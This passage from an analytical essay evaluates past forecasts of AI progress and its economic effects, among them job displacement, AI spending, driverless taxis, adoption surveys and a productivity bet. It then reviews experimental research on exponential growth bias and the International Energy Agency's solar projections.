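Nora looks almost as good as Walter in the fast period. The difference becomes obvious only when progress slows, or when a grader checks whether each of them gave higher probabilities to the developments that happened than to those that did not. Nora gave every development the same probability. A sceptic who always says 20% would score excellently in the slow period and poorly in the fast one.

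By this test, Kokotajlo's record reflects more than enthusiasm and good timing. He wrote that self-driving cars would not arrive soon and that AI would not visibly speed up economic growth by 2026. His errors also went both ways, since Diplomacy came earlier than he expected and the chip factories came later. Branwen was not bullish about everything either, because he doubted that large companies would follow OpenAI. Brooks's record up to 2021 is harder to distinguish from a fixed bias toward caution. He was cautious about both self-driving cars and language models, and was right about cars, where progress was slow.

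There is another reason not to infer too much from Kokotajlo's success. In a later note on the story, he wrote that many readers who thought human-level AI was more than twenty years away had found his account of the years to 2026 plausible. If so, the story's accuracy does not show that his view of AI was better than theirs, because they largely agreed about those years. His view differed from theirs in the part he never published. In 2021, his median date for human-level AI was around 2029, and in his unfinished draft AI systems took over the world in 2027. Grades of the published story leave out this prediction, which was his most unusual.

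His next scenario, *AI 2027*, is a better test of skill, because he was already well known as a forecaster when it appeared in April 2025, so it wasn't singled out afterward for being right. Nardo judges that its technical forecasts were roughly on track as of December 2026. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected China to bring its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently.

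## Did AI spread through the economy as fast as forecast?

Kokotajlo's story was least reliable about what companies, governments and factories would do, which is mostly what forecasts of AI's economic effects try to predict. Between 2019 and early 2022, consultants, executives and economists predicted how much the world would spend on AI, how many jobs machines would take over, and when taxis would drive themselves. Spending seems to have grown faster than forecast, while driverless taxis came years late. Nobody knows how many jobs machines had displaced by 2025, because nobody counted them.

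### Eighty-five million jobs

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* contains the most quoted job forecast of the period. It estimated that by 2025 machines and algorithms might displace 85 million jobs across 15 industries and 26 economies, and that 97 million new roles might emerge. Two years earlier, as the NZ Herald pointed out, the Forum had predicted 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created. The expected net gain had shrunk from 58 million to 12 million.

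Both totals for 2025 come from a survey of employers. On average, they expected redundant roles to fall from 15.4% of their staff to 9%, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%. It is unclear how the Forum converted these shares into numbers of jobs. The shares alone imply a net loss, since the fall of 6.4 points is larger than the rise of 5.7. The two totals also imply workforces of different sizes, 1.3 billion people if 85 million is 6.4% and 1.7 billion if 97 million is 5.7%. The Forum must have made some further adjustment, perhaps by weighting countries or industries.

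The forecast can't be scored. Statistical agencies count jobs, hires and dismissals, but they don't generally record why a job disappeared. A clerk's job that vanished in 2021 might have been lost to software, the pandemic, or a lower-paid clerk abroad. Total employment doesn't help, because 85 million losses and 97 million gains would nearly cancel out. The Forum also said only that these changes "may" happen.

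The closest check on the Forum's forecast is a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 for a National Bureau of Economic Research paper. More than 90% reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm in the previous three years, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026). The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. The survey does not refute the Forum's figures, which covered every kind of machine and many more countries, but it makes it unlikely that AI alone had displaced jobs on anything like the forecast scale by 2025.

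Economists still disagree about smaller effects. Erik Brynjolfsson has reported a fall of roughly 16% in new hires in sectors exposed to AI, but The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that technology companies had overhired in earlier years and were cutting costs anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but judged the overall effect on the labour market small and somewhat mixed.

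The Forum also forecast that in 2025 people and machines would spend equal time on the tasks that made up work in 2020. This is hard to grade because the figure was an average of senior executives' estimates, and there is no obvious way to count the hours worked by software such as a spreadsheet. The fairest test would be to ask the same kind of executives the same question again, though that would still measure their impressions.

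### Spending on AI

Spending is easier to measure, provided everyone agrees on what counts as AI spending. *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Is Expected to Double in Four Years*, an August 2020 forecast from the market-research company IDC, put AI spending at $50.1 billion in 2020 and more than $110 billion in 2024, which is growth of about 22% a year.

IDC's later figures are far higher than its 2020 forecast. Murat, Hamel and colleagues (2023), in *IDC FutureScape*, expected businesses to spend $166 billion on AI in 2023, about 50% more than IDC had forecast for 2024. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) forecasts growth of 29% a year. Working back from $632 billion at that rate gives about $228 billion for 2024, slightly more than twice the 2020 forecast. Spending would then have grown by about 46% a year since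 2020.

However, IDC may have counted different things in 2020 and 2024. By 2024 it had renamed its guide to AI spending and given it an entirely new list of uses. The 2024 guide included business applications that had AI at their core, as well as servers, storage and consulting. But it seems unlikely that changed definitions explain the whole gap, because more than half of the 2024 total would have to be spending that IDC would not have counted in 2020.

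Failing to foresee ChatGPT and the boom that followed doesn't seem to explain IDC's error. IDC's growth rates for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, imply spending of only about $31 billion in 2024. Without it, the total would still have been nearly $200 billion. Either older kinds of AI grew much faster than IDC had expected, or IDC had started to call more things AI. The forecast was probably too low, but the measured size of the error is unreliable, especially since both the forecast and the later figures are IDC's own estimates.

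### OpenAI's sales and Altman's five years

A smaller forecast from 2020 has the advantage of including probabilities. In July of that year Ought, a research organisation building forecasting software, offered to answer readers' questions, spending up to an hour on each. One reader asked when OpenAI would have earned a total of $100 million from its API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. OpenAI had opened the API a month earlier.

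Ought's *Delegate a forecast* (2020) gave a 90% chance that the API would eventually earn $100 million in total, with a median date of 17 April 2022 if it did. The forecaster noted that subscription software companies had taken about eight years to reach $100 million a year, but that a running total would reach that sum sooner. The forecaster also noted that $100 million was 3.8% of world spending on chatbots in 2019 and less than a thousandth of spending on video games, both markets that the API might serve.

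OpenAI did not publish a running total of API revenue, so nobody outside the company can say exactly when it passed $100 million. The company's revenue from all products reached a rate of about $2 billion a year in 2023, so the API had very likely passed $100 million by the end of 2024. Most of that growth came after ChatGPT's release, so the forecast's median was probably too early, although the forecaster had suspected it was a bit late. The forecast was openly uncertain across 2021 to 2024, so an error of a year or so would not count heavily against it.

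The same answer cites an offer by Eliezer Yudkowsky to bet that services like GPT would bring in $1 billion in 2025. He would have won. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* puts AI revenue in late 2025 at about $50 billion a year, and even if systems like GPT earned only a tenth of that, they would have brought in five times his figure.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a less precise forecast in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He predicted that within five years "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice, and that within ten years they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. The five-year period ended in March 2026.

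Read literally, Sam Altman's forecasts about legal documents and medical advice came true, except that no outcome could settle whether the programs "can think". Anyone can give a chatbot a contract or a list of symptoms and get an answer that is often useful. Boys Who Cried AI's *Sam Altman*, an entry in an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, marks the forecast as wrong because no system does this reliably, to a professional standard and without human oversight. Altman had not promised any of those things. The archive also counts the lack of robots on assembly lines against him, although he gave that forecast until 2031. Still, the grader has a point about how readers would have understood him. Altman's essay was about economic upheaval, and a program that reads a contract for a lawyer who then checks every line changes the economy much less than one that replaces the lawyer.

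### Driverless taxis

The promises about driverless taxis were more specific, and many of them, including Musk's million Tesla robotaxis, had clearly failed by the end of 2020. But a forecast only that some paying passengers would ride without a driver by then would have been right, because Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened such a service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix that October. People badly overestimated how quickly it would spread.

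The service has since grown into a real business. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That is one ride a day for every twenty cars Musk had promised six years earlier. Waymo also operates in other states, but not on a scale that would change the comparison much.

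Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise analytics data described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing alone does not prove that Waymo caused this. If it did, a technology that badly missed its forecasts has begun to affect people's wages in one city while hardly registering in national statistics.

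### Many users, fewer firms

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI, less than three years after its release. Firms have adopted AI more slowly, though how much more slowly depends on what surveys ask. In September 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. At first 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did.

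Other surveys produced very different results. The table includes figures that Mint collected, the American part of the executive survey in @IT, and a Goldman Sachs survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

| Question | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | Late 2025 | About 10% |
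| The same, counting large firms in proportion to their staff | November 2025 | 11% |
| Working-age Americans using generative AI at work every day | August 2025 | 12.6% |
| Americans using generative AI at work | September 2025 | 37% |
| US firms using AI, according to the financial company Ramp | 2025 | About 40% |
| US firms using any AI, according to their executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |
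| Small firms whose owners had taken a Goldman Sachs course | August 2026 | 86% |

The figures in the table vary so widely that they could support a claim that most American businesses had adopted AI or that few had. The low figures come from asking a representative sample a narrow question. A bakery owner who uses a chatbot to draft job adverts might well answer no to the Census Bureau, because the chatbot does not help to make bread. The Goldman Sachs figure comes from people who had chosen to take a business course, and even among them only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

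In late 2025 the Census Bureau replaced its question with a broader one about the use of AI in any business function. A business that had answered no before could now answer yes without having changed anything. Combining the two series therefore produces a jump in adoption that comes from the wording.

On the original question, adoption grew by more than half each year, which is fast for a business technology, but the growth was uneven. In November 2025, Mint estimated that the share weighted by staff had recently fallen by a percentage point, with a sharp drop among firms employing more than 250 people. The share of adults using generative AI at work every day had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. Nobody in 2020 forecast any of these figures, because the survey questions did not exist, so we cannot use them to judge whether a particular forecaster was right. A forecast of "AI adoption"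 that specified no survey question could be correct or wrong by a factor of eight, depending on which question was used to check it.

### The bet on productivity

If AI lets people do more in each hour of work, labour productivity, the value of output per hour, should eventually rise. Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας* reports that two economists bet on this in 2020. Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, predicted that productivity in private American business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University predicted that it would not. The stake is $400, for charity, and in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet".

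Recent history supported Gordon. Productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, so Brynjolfsson needed growth to speed up by more than 60%. Gordon thought slow growth would last. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) describes his view that the long expansion of living standards might be ending, though he accepted that the pandemic would help growth a little by pushing firms to digitise.

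Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity grew by 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, against 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). About 6.75 of the ten years have passed. To average 1.8% over the whole decade, growth in the remaining 3.25 years has to be

(10 × 1.8 − 6.75 × 2.2) / 3.25 ≈ 1.0% a year.

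Even if productivity growth fell back to the 1.1% of the 2010s from now on, Brynjolfsson would narrowly win, but the official figures could still be revised. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised average growth for the cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. If the true figure were 2.0%, Brynjolfsson would need growth of about 1.4% a year from now on to win. The 14 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* by August 2026 gave him a 66% chance, which seems reasonable, though perhaps a little low given the latest quarter.

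Winning the bet would not prove him right about AI, because its terms mention only productivity, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* lists several possible causes. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is low, and this raises the average even if nobody works any better. Firms also invested heavily in data centres. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero once they excluded the effect of such investment.

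Brynjolfsson disagrees. In February 2026 he argued that the United States was entering a "harvest phase", in which firms' earlier work on AI was starting to pay off. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, while Mint estimated 1.9% in the same month. He acknowledged that the data were noisy and that it would take several more quarters to confirm a trend. The Decoder notes that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Daniel Rock, another co-founder, thinks that the visible gains come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to have contributed. If Rock is right, the bet is a better test of the AI that existed when it was made than of generative AI.

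Even large productivity gains in one job barely change the national figure. Syverson (2026) calculates a sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's growth by its share of all hours worked. In Brynjolfsson's research, an AI assistant made some customer-service agents as much as 34% more productive. If every customer-service agent in the country gained that much, and they worked 2% of all hours, national productivity would get a one-time rise of about 0.7%. Spread over five years, that is 0.14 percentage points a year, which is less than the Bureau's March update changed the average.

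### Why useful systems spread slowly

The gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects was already a puzzle before GPT-3. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) asked why productivity growth was so weak when the technology seemed so promising. They considered whether the hopes were false, whether the statistics missed the gains, and whether a few firms were keeping the benefits to themselves. They thought the most important reason was delay, because firms need years to reorganise around a new technology.

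Their argument also explains why measured productivity can fall before it rises. Imagine a firm of 100 people who produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 90. The staff work the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm has built something valuable that statisticians do not count. When the new process starts working, output rises to 120 and measured productivity jumps. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. It is plausible, and personal computers took nearly a decade to show their full effect. But an optimist can always explain weak figures by saying that the gains are still to come. To test the explanation, someone would have to say in advance how long the dip should last.

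Reliability is a separate obstacle. Benchmarks usually measure a system's average performance, but its worst performance often matters to a business. Minerva's score of 50% on MATH was impressive, but a system that gets half its answers wrong is not reliable enough for work such as accounting. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Driverless cars need to be far more reliable than this. American drivers travel roughly a hundred million miles for each fatal crash, so a few thousand flawless trips provide almost no evidence about whether a driverless car is as safe.

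Regulation delays adoption most where mistakes hurt other people. Waymo needs a permit to carry passengers in California, and a chatbot that gives good medical advice cannot sign a prescription. Even excellent systems would face some delay, because regulators would first need evidence of their quality.

Spreading AI also takes a lot of capital. Waymo has to buy and maintain a car for every few passengers it carries at once, and Hubbard reports that nearly half the miles its cars drive in California are empty, so each paid mile has to cover the cost of almost two. AI developers need data centres, and according to Mint, large technology companies will spend $5 trillion on them by 2030. To justify this, they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue, thirteen times what they were earning in late 2025.

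ChatGPT avoided most of these obstacles, at least for its users. They already had phones and computers, needed no permit, could ignore a bad answer, and had to change only their own habits. That is probably why its user numbers grew so quickly while deeper uses lagged. Executives show the same pattern. In the survey of 6,000 firms, 69% used some kind of AI, but their executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never did. They reported an average productivity gain of about 0.3% over three years and expect 1.4% over the next three. *Firm Data on AI* records the 1.4% as a forecast, and *High hopes* compares it to an inkblot test, since optimists and sceptics can each see what they like in it.

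So far, the clearest national economic effects have come from building AI rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had raised the prices of memory chips and other supplies, and that these increases, together with higher software prices, were enough to raise headline inflation. Forecasters in 2020 who worried about AI's effect on the economy were mostly thinking about jobs.

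### Does Amara's law fit?

Amara's law is that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is credited to Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. Driverless taxis fit the first half of the law well, and the forecast for OpenAI's API also fits it if the median was indeed too early.

Other forecasts do not. IDC looked only four years ahead and seems to have underestimated spending. Gordon is losing a bet about the 2020s because growth has been faster than he predicted, whatever the cause. Taken literally, Altman's five-year claims roughly came true. The Forum's figure of 85 million jobs might be the largest overestimate, but it cannot count as evidence because nobody knows the outcome.

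Amara's law is hard to test, partly because Amara gave no dates. If the short run can last two years or twenty, a supporter can assign every overestimate to the short run and every underestimate to the long run, and the law will never fail. A fair test would need the same people to forecast the same quantity over several time spans, before anyone knew the results. The closest case here is revenue from language models, where a forecast of $100 million by April 2022 was probably too high and the $1 billion for 2025 in a bet Yudkowsky offered was far too low. That matches the pattern Amara described, but the two figures came from different people and measured different quantities, and Yudkowsky was offering a bet he expected to win, not giving his median estimate.

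Amara's law is also about a technology's effects, while the Hypermind contestants were forecasting abilities. They underestimated progress within a single year, but that doesn't contradict the law, because a high score on a mathematics test is not an effect on the world. A forecaster in 2021 could have predicted higher test scores and later robotaxis without contradiction, and would have been more accurate about both.

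## Do people extend growth in a straight line?

Experiments over the past fifty years have repeatedly found exponential growth bias, which psychologists and economists often describe as extending growth in a straight line. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After one year it is 2, and after five it is 32. Someone who sees it grow by 1 in the first year and expects the same increase every year will predict 6 after five years. The actual and predicted values are close at first, at 4 and 3 after two years, but after ten years they are 1,024 and 11.

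In experiments, most people greatly underestimate fast growth. But few extend it in an exactly straight line, and some expect even less growth than a straight line would give.

### Guessing how a series continues

*Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) was probably the first published experiment on the bias. In it, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the answer is about 22,000. Ninety per cent of people guessed less than half of that.

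Wagenaar and Sagaria described these guesses with a simple model. If the true growth factor is e^b a year, people behave as if it were

αe^(βb).

β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α reflects their general willingness to name large numbers. Both equal 1 for an accurate person. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and only 0.04 for most who saw a graph.

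In the series above, b is 1. With a β of 0.20 and an α of 1, a person would expect growth of 22% a year and predict about 400. Adding the last increase, from 55 to 148, again each year would give 613. So a typical person may have predicted less than a straight line would give, although an α of 1.1 would raise the prediction to about 650.

A low guess in this experiment is not always a mistake, because five numbers do not determine how a series continues. The right answer is 22,000 only if the growth factor stays the same. The simplest polynomial that passes through all five numbers reaches only about 4,350 in the tenth year, though the typical guesses implied by the model are far below even that.

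Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, avoided this problem by stating how fast the quantity grew. In March 2020 they asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, to estimate without a calculator how many cases of an infectious disease a hypothetical country with 974 cases would have after 30 days. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They told one group the daily growth rate and the other how long cases took to double, which is the same information.

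| Speed of growth | Correct answer | Median answer, given the growth rate | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | About 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |

At the higher speed, a straight line would give about 8,600 cases. The group that saw the growth rate therefore expected somewhat more cases than a straight line would give, but only about 1.5% of the correct answer. The other group's median is what someone would get by rounding 974 up to 1,000 and doubling it eight times instead of ten.

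### Putting a number on the bias

Economists use simpler formulas than Wagenaar and Sagaria's. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, kept β and dropped α. If a quantity starts at K and grows at a rate r for t years, a biased person predicts

K(1 + r)^(βt).

In the doubling example, someone who answers 6 instead of 32 has a β of about 0.52.

Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, instead treated each person's answer as a mixture of the correct value and a straight line:

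wK(1 + r)^t + (1 − w)K(1 + rt).

Here w is the weight on the correct value. In the doubling example, a w of 0 gives 6, a w of 0.5 gives 19, and a w of 1 gives 32.

The choice of formula strongly affects how severe the bias appears. For the median answer of 15,000 in the Swiss experiment, β is about 0.39, which sounds as if the students accounted for two-fifths of the growth. On Levy and Tasoff's scale, the same answer has a w of about 0.006, which sounds as if they almost completely ignored compounding. The formulas also differ over longer periods. If someone answers 6 for year five, Stango and Zinman's formula predicts an answer of 36 for year ten, while Levy and Tasoff's predicts 11.

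Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of the US population for accurate answers. They estimated that about a third of people, a large share but still a minority, were fully biased (w = 0), meaning that they extended growth in a straight line.

### Borrowing, saving and confidence

The bias matters for personal finance because debts and savings compound. Stango and Zinman used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which people estimated the total they would repay for a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that total implied. If someone expects to repay $1,200, the true rate is about 35% a year, not the obvious answer of 20%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month.

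The households with the larger errors borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans. These differences remained after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other household characteristics. Levy and Tasoff likewise found that more biased people had accumulated fewer assets. Neither result shows that the bias caused the behaviour. People can also get the instalment question wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks every month, which is a different mistake from ignoring compounding.

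People often don't realize how badly they misjudge exponential growth. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (*Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, 2017) found that participants overestimated how well they had answered questions about it, and how well they could answer them with a spreadsheet. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to pay for advice or look for a better tool. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (*Misperception of Exponential Growth*, 2019) offered participants help with the arithmetic, and the amount they would pay for it had little to do with how much it would have improved their answers.

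### Coronavirus cases

The pandemic let psychologists study the bias while people lived through a fast-growing problem. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with American participants in the second half of March 2020.

In the first study, participants estimated the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. This fits a tendency to remember growth as flatter than it was, but someone who remembered only a rough average for the five days would have made the same pattern of errors. Conservatives also underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this to President Trump's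 remarks playing down the virus, which suggests that the answers depended partly on what people had heard about the virus, not only on how they handle numbers.

The third study was a cleaner test because it concerned the future. Participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. One group answered directly. The other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final estimates were 173% higher. This group also became more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown.

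### What reduces the error?

Intermediate steps had not helped in earlier experiments. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, report that people who continued a series year by year applied the same low growth factor at every step, so they did no better than people who made one large jump. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their participants were more receptive because the virus was frightening and constantly in the news. A simpler explanation is that the participants already knew the doubling time, and each step was exactly one doubling. If so, steps help people apply a growth rate they already know but don't help them find one in a series of numbers.

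In their second study, Lammers and colleagues also tried a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. People who read it gave estimates that curved upwards more. But the other group wasn't told the doubling time, so the study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the number.

The Swiss experiment provides better evidence for doubling times, since both groups had equivalent information. At 26% a day, the share of students whose answers were too low fell from 90% to 67% when they saw a doubling time, and at 9% a day it fell from 65% to 41%. A doubling time replaces a hard power with a few easy multiplications. The exact conversion is

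doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r),

and for slow growth it is enough to divide 70 by the percentage rate. Readers of Econlib (2009), an economics website, mentioned this rule when they discussed a study that asked how much national income would rise in 25 years if it grew by 5% a year. By the rule, income doubles every 14 years, so 25 years is about 1.8 doublings and income ends up about 3.4 times as large. That is a rise of roughly 240%, whereas adding 5% of the original income each year gives 125%.

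Doubling times help less when the growth rate itself changes. Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. A student's answer should equal the difference between her estimates for the two speeds. Most students who saw this question first undervalued the change, even relative to their own low estimates. According to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times gave a number smaller than that difference.

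Turning a series upside down also helps, for example by showing people how much petrol a dollar buys instead of the rising price of petrol. Timmers and Wagenaar tested 35 Dutch students on falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 five years later. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with about 0.20 for rising series, and the best quarter of the students were close to the correct answers. The experiment is also strong evidence that people do not simply draw a straight line, because a line through the last two numbers would fall below zero within a year, but the students' estimates were too high.

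People can underestimate growth more when they see more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve. The estimates from three points were about three times as high as those from seven. With more points, the steps between them are smaller, and people seem to judge growth from these steps. The students who saw three points were more willing to name a large number, but they had not understood the growth rate any better.

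Explicit calculation removes the arithmetic error if the person knows what to calculate. Someone who mistakes exponential growth for linear growth can add five steps of 1 to 1 on a calculator, correctly get 6, and still have the wrong forecast.

### Do logarithmic charts help?

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. This should make the growth easier to extend, because people extend straight lines well. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that their estimates for linear trends were precise and largely unbiased, but that they misjudged exponential ones.

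In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. At average growth rates of 31% and 34% a day, logarithmic charts produced clearly better estimates than ordinary ones. At higher rates, estimates suffered mainly when an ordinary chart's axis ran up to 10,000, which squashed the early growth into a nearly flat line. When the axis fitted the data, ordinary charts did about as well as logarithmic ones.

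The growth rate in these imaginary epidemics fell every day, so anyone who extended the latest part of a logarithmic chart in a straight line would have predicted too many cases. Some volunteers may have come close to the right answer because caution offset this error. A logarithmic chart makes it easy to extend the current growth rate, which leads to overestimates when that rate is about to fall.

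*Is my visualization better than yours?*, a 2023 experiment, found that people made more errors when describing what a logarithmic chart showed, but that ordinary charts misled them more about the future. A short lesson reduced both problems. But the simple graphical aid tested in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* did not change people's bias.

### Does expertise protect people?

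Expertise does not seem to protect people much from the bias. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it even among people with more mathematical skill or relevant experience of growth. In the 2023 chart experiment, participants with a background in formal sciences did no better before the lesson than those from the humanities, but they learned more from it. Experience may also help people learn, since Lammers and colleagues describe evidence that people in Israel, who had lived through very high inflation in the early 1980s, were more receptive to information that corrected the bias.

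Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it either. Of the Swiss students who saw growth rates, 83% thought most other participants had answered too low, yet 90% of them had underestimated the faster growth themselves.

But these experiments mostly measure quick intuition. Schonger and Sele ruled out calculators, and Wagenaar and Timmers allowed 20 seconds per problem. An expert with a spreadsheet can calculate compound growth exactly, so the results may not apply to professional forecasters, including those who forecast AI. Professionals can still forecast straight-line growth, but usually because of their assumptions.

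### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, produced the best-known example of professional projections that were repeatedly too low. Through much of the 2010s, the main scenario in its annual *World Energy Outlook* showed the world installing solar panels at roughly the current pace for years to come. Annual installations instead rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023, an average increase of about 27% a year.

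If annual installations stay constant, total capacity grows in a straight line. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar power at the end of 2010. Adding 17 gigawatts a year would have brought the total to about 240 by the end of 2022, but it passed 1,000 that year. The Agency raised its starting point as new figures came in, but each new forecast still showed annual installations staying nearly flat.

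The Agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one shows what would happen under policies that governments have already adopted or announced. This answers part of the criticism, because if governments keep adding subsidies, a scenario that excludes new ones will be too low every year, even if its makers understand exponential growth.

The reply does not explain the whole gap. Solar panels became much cheaper, which increases installations even when policy stays the same, so the scenarios also depended on cautious assumptions about cost and how quickly the industry could expand. The Agency also publishes five-year outlooks for renewable energy that it does call forecasts, and it repeatedly had to raise those for solar too. But its analysts used detailed models, so the solar record is weak evidence that they shared the intuition of the people in the experiments.

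### When growth is about to stop

A forecaster who has learned about exponential growth bias may make the opposite mistake and extend a growth rate past the point where something limits it. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the processes people call exponential run into a capacity limit, and that a logistic curve may describe them better in the long run. This S-shaped curve starts out almost exactly like exponential growth, then slows as it approaches a ceiling.

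Suppose a quantity starts at 1, at first nearly doubles each year, and cannot exceed 100. One such curve is

y(t) = 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)).

The curve reaches 13.9 in year four and 24.4 in year five. A forecaster in year five who continues the latest growth factor predicts 408 for year ten, more than four times the ceiling. Someone who adds the latest yearly step of 10.5 five times predicts 77. The actual value is 91, so the straight line is much closer.

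The growth factor gives some warning of the slowdown, falling from 1.98 in the first year to 1.76 in the fifth while the yearly increases are still getting bigger. With real data, random variation can easily hide such a small decline, and the ceiling is rarely known in advance.

The coronavirus studies show how quickly a forecast can become too high if it assumes that exponential growth will continue. At the end of March 2020, the United States had about 200,000 recorded cases. If they had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 6.4 million by the middle of April. The actual count was a little over 600,000, partly because people had started to keep apart. A participant who understood exponential growth perfectly but assumed the doubling would continue would have predicted about ten times too many cases.

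People often expect trends to weaken, and outside the laboratory they are often right. In many of the experiments, expecting a slowdown could not make answers more accurate, because the instructions fixed the growth rate or said that nothing would interrupt the growth. A forecaster has to judge whether the growth rate will last and calculate what happens if it does. Correcting for exponential growth bias helps only with the calculation.

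## Was straight-line thinking the reason AI forecasts were too low?

Straight-line thinking does not explain the best-known miss. The Hypermind contestants of 2021 expected scores on the MATH benchmark to rise by more points each year than the year before, so their forecast already curved upwards. It was too low mainly because Google found a better way to train a model on mathematics, and the record rose in one year by about as much as the contestants had expected in four. Other misses had other causes, and some may have had more to do with how researchers treat a published test than with how forecasters think.

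### The shape of the MATH forecast

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. A straight line through 6.9% and 12.7% rises 5.8 points a year and reaches about 30% in 2025, or a few points more if we count the exact months. The contestants expected roughly 20 points more than that.

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress, because five points mean more at some scores than at others. A program that goes from 50% to 55% has improved slightly, but one that goes from 94% to 99% has got rid of five-sixths of its mistakes. Log-odds allow for this. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers, p, divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

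log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

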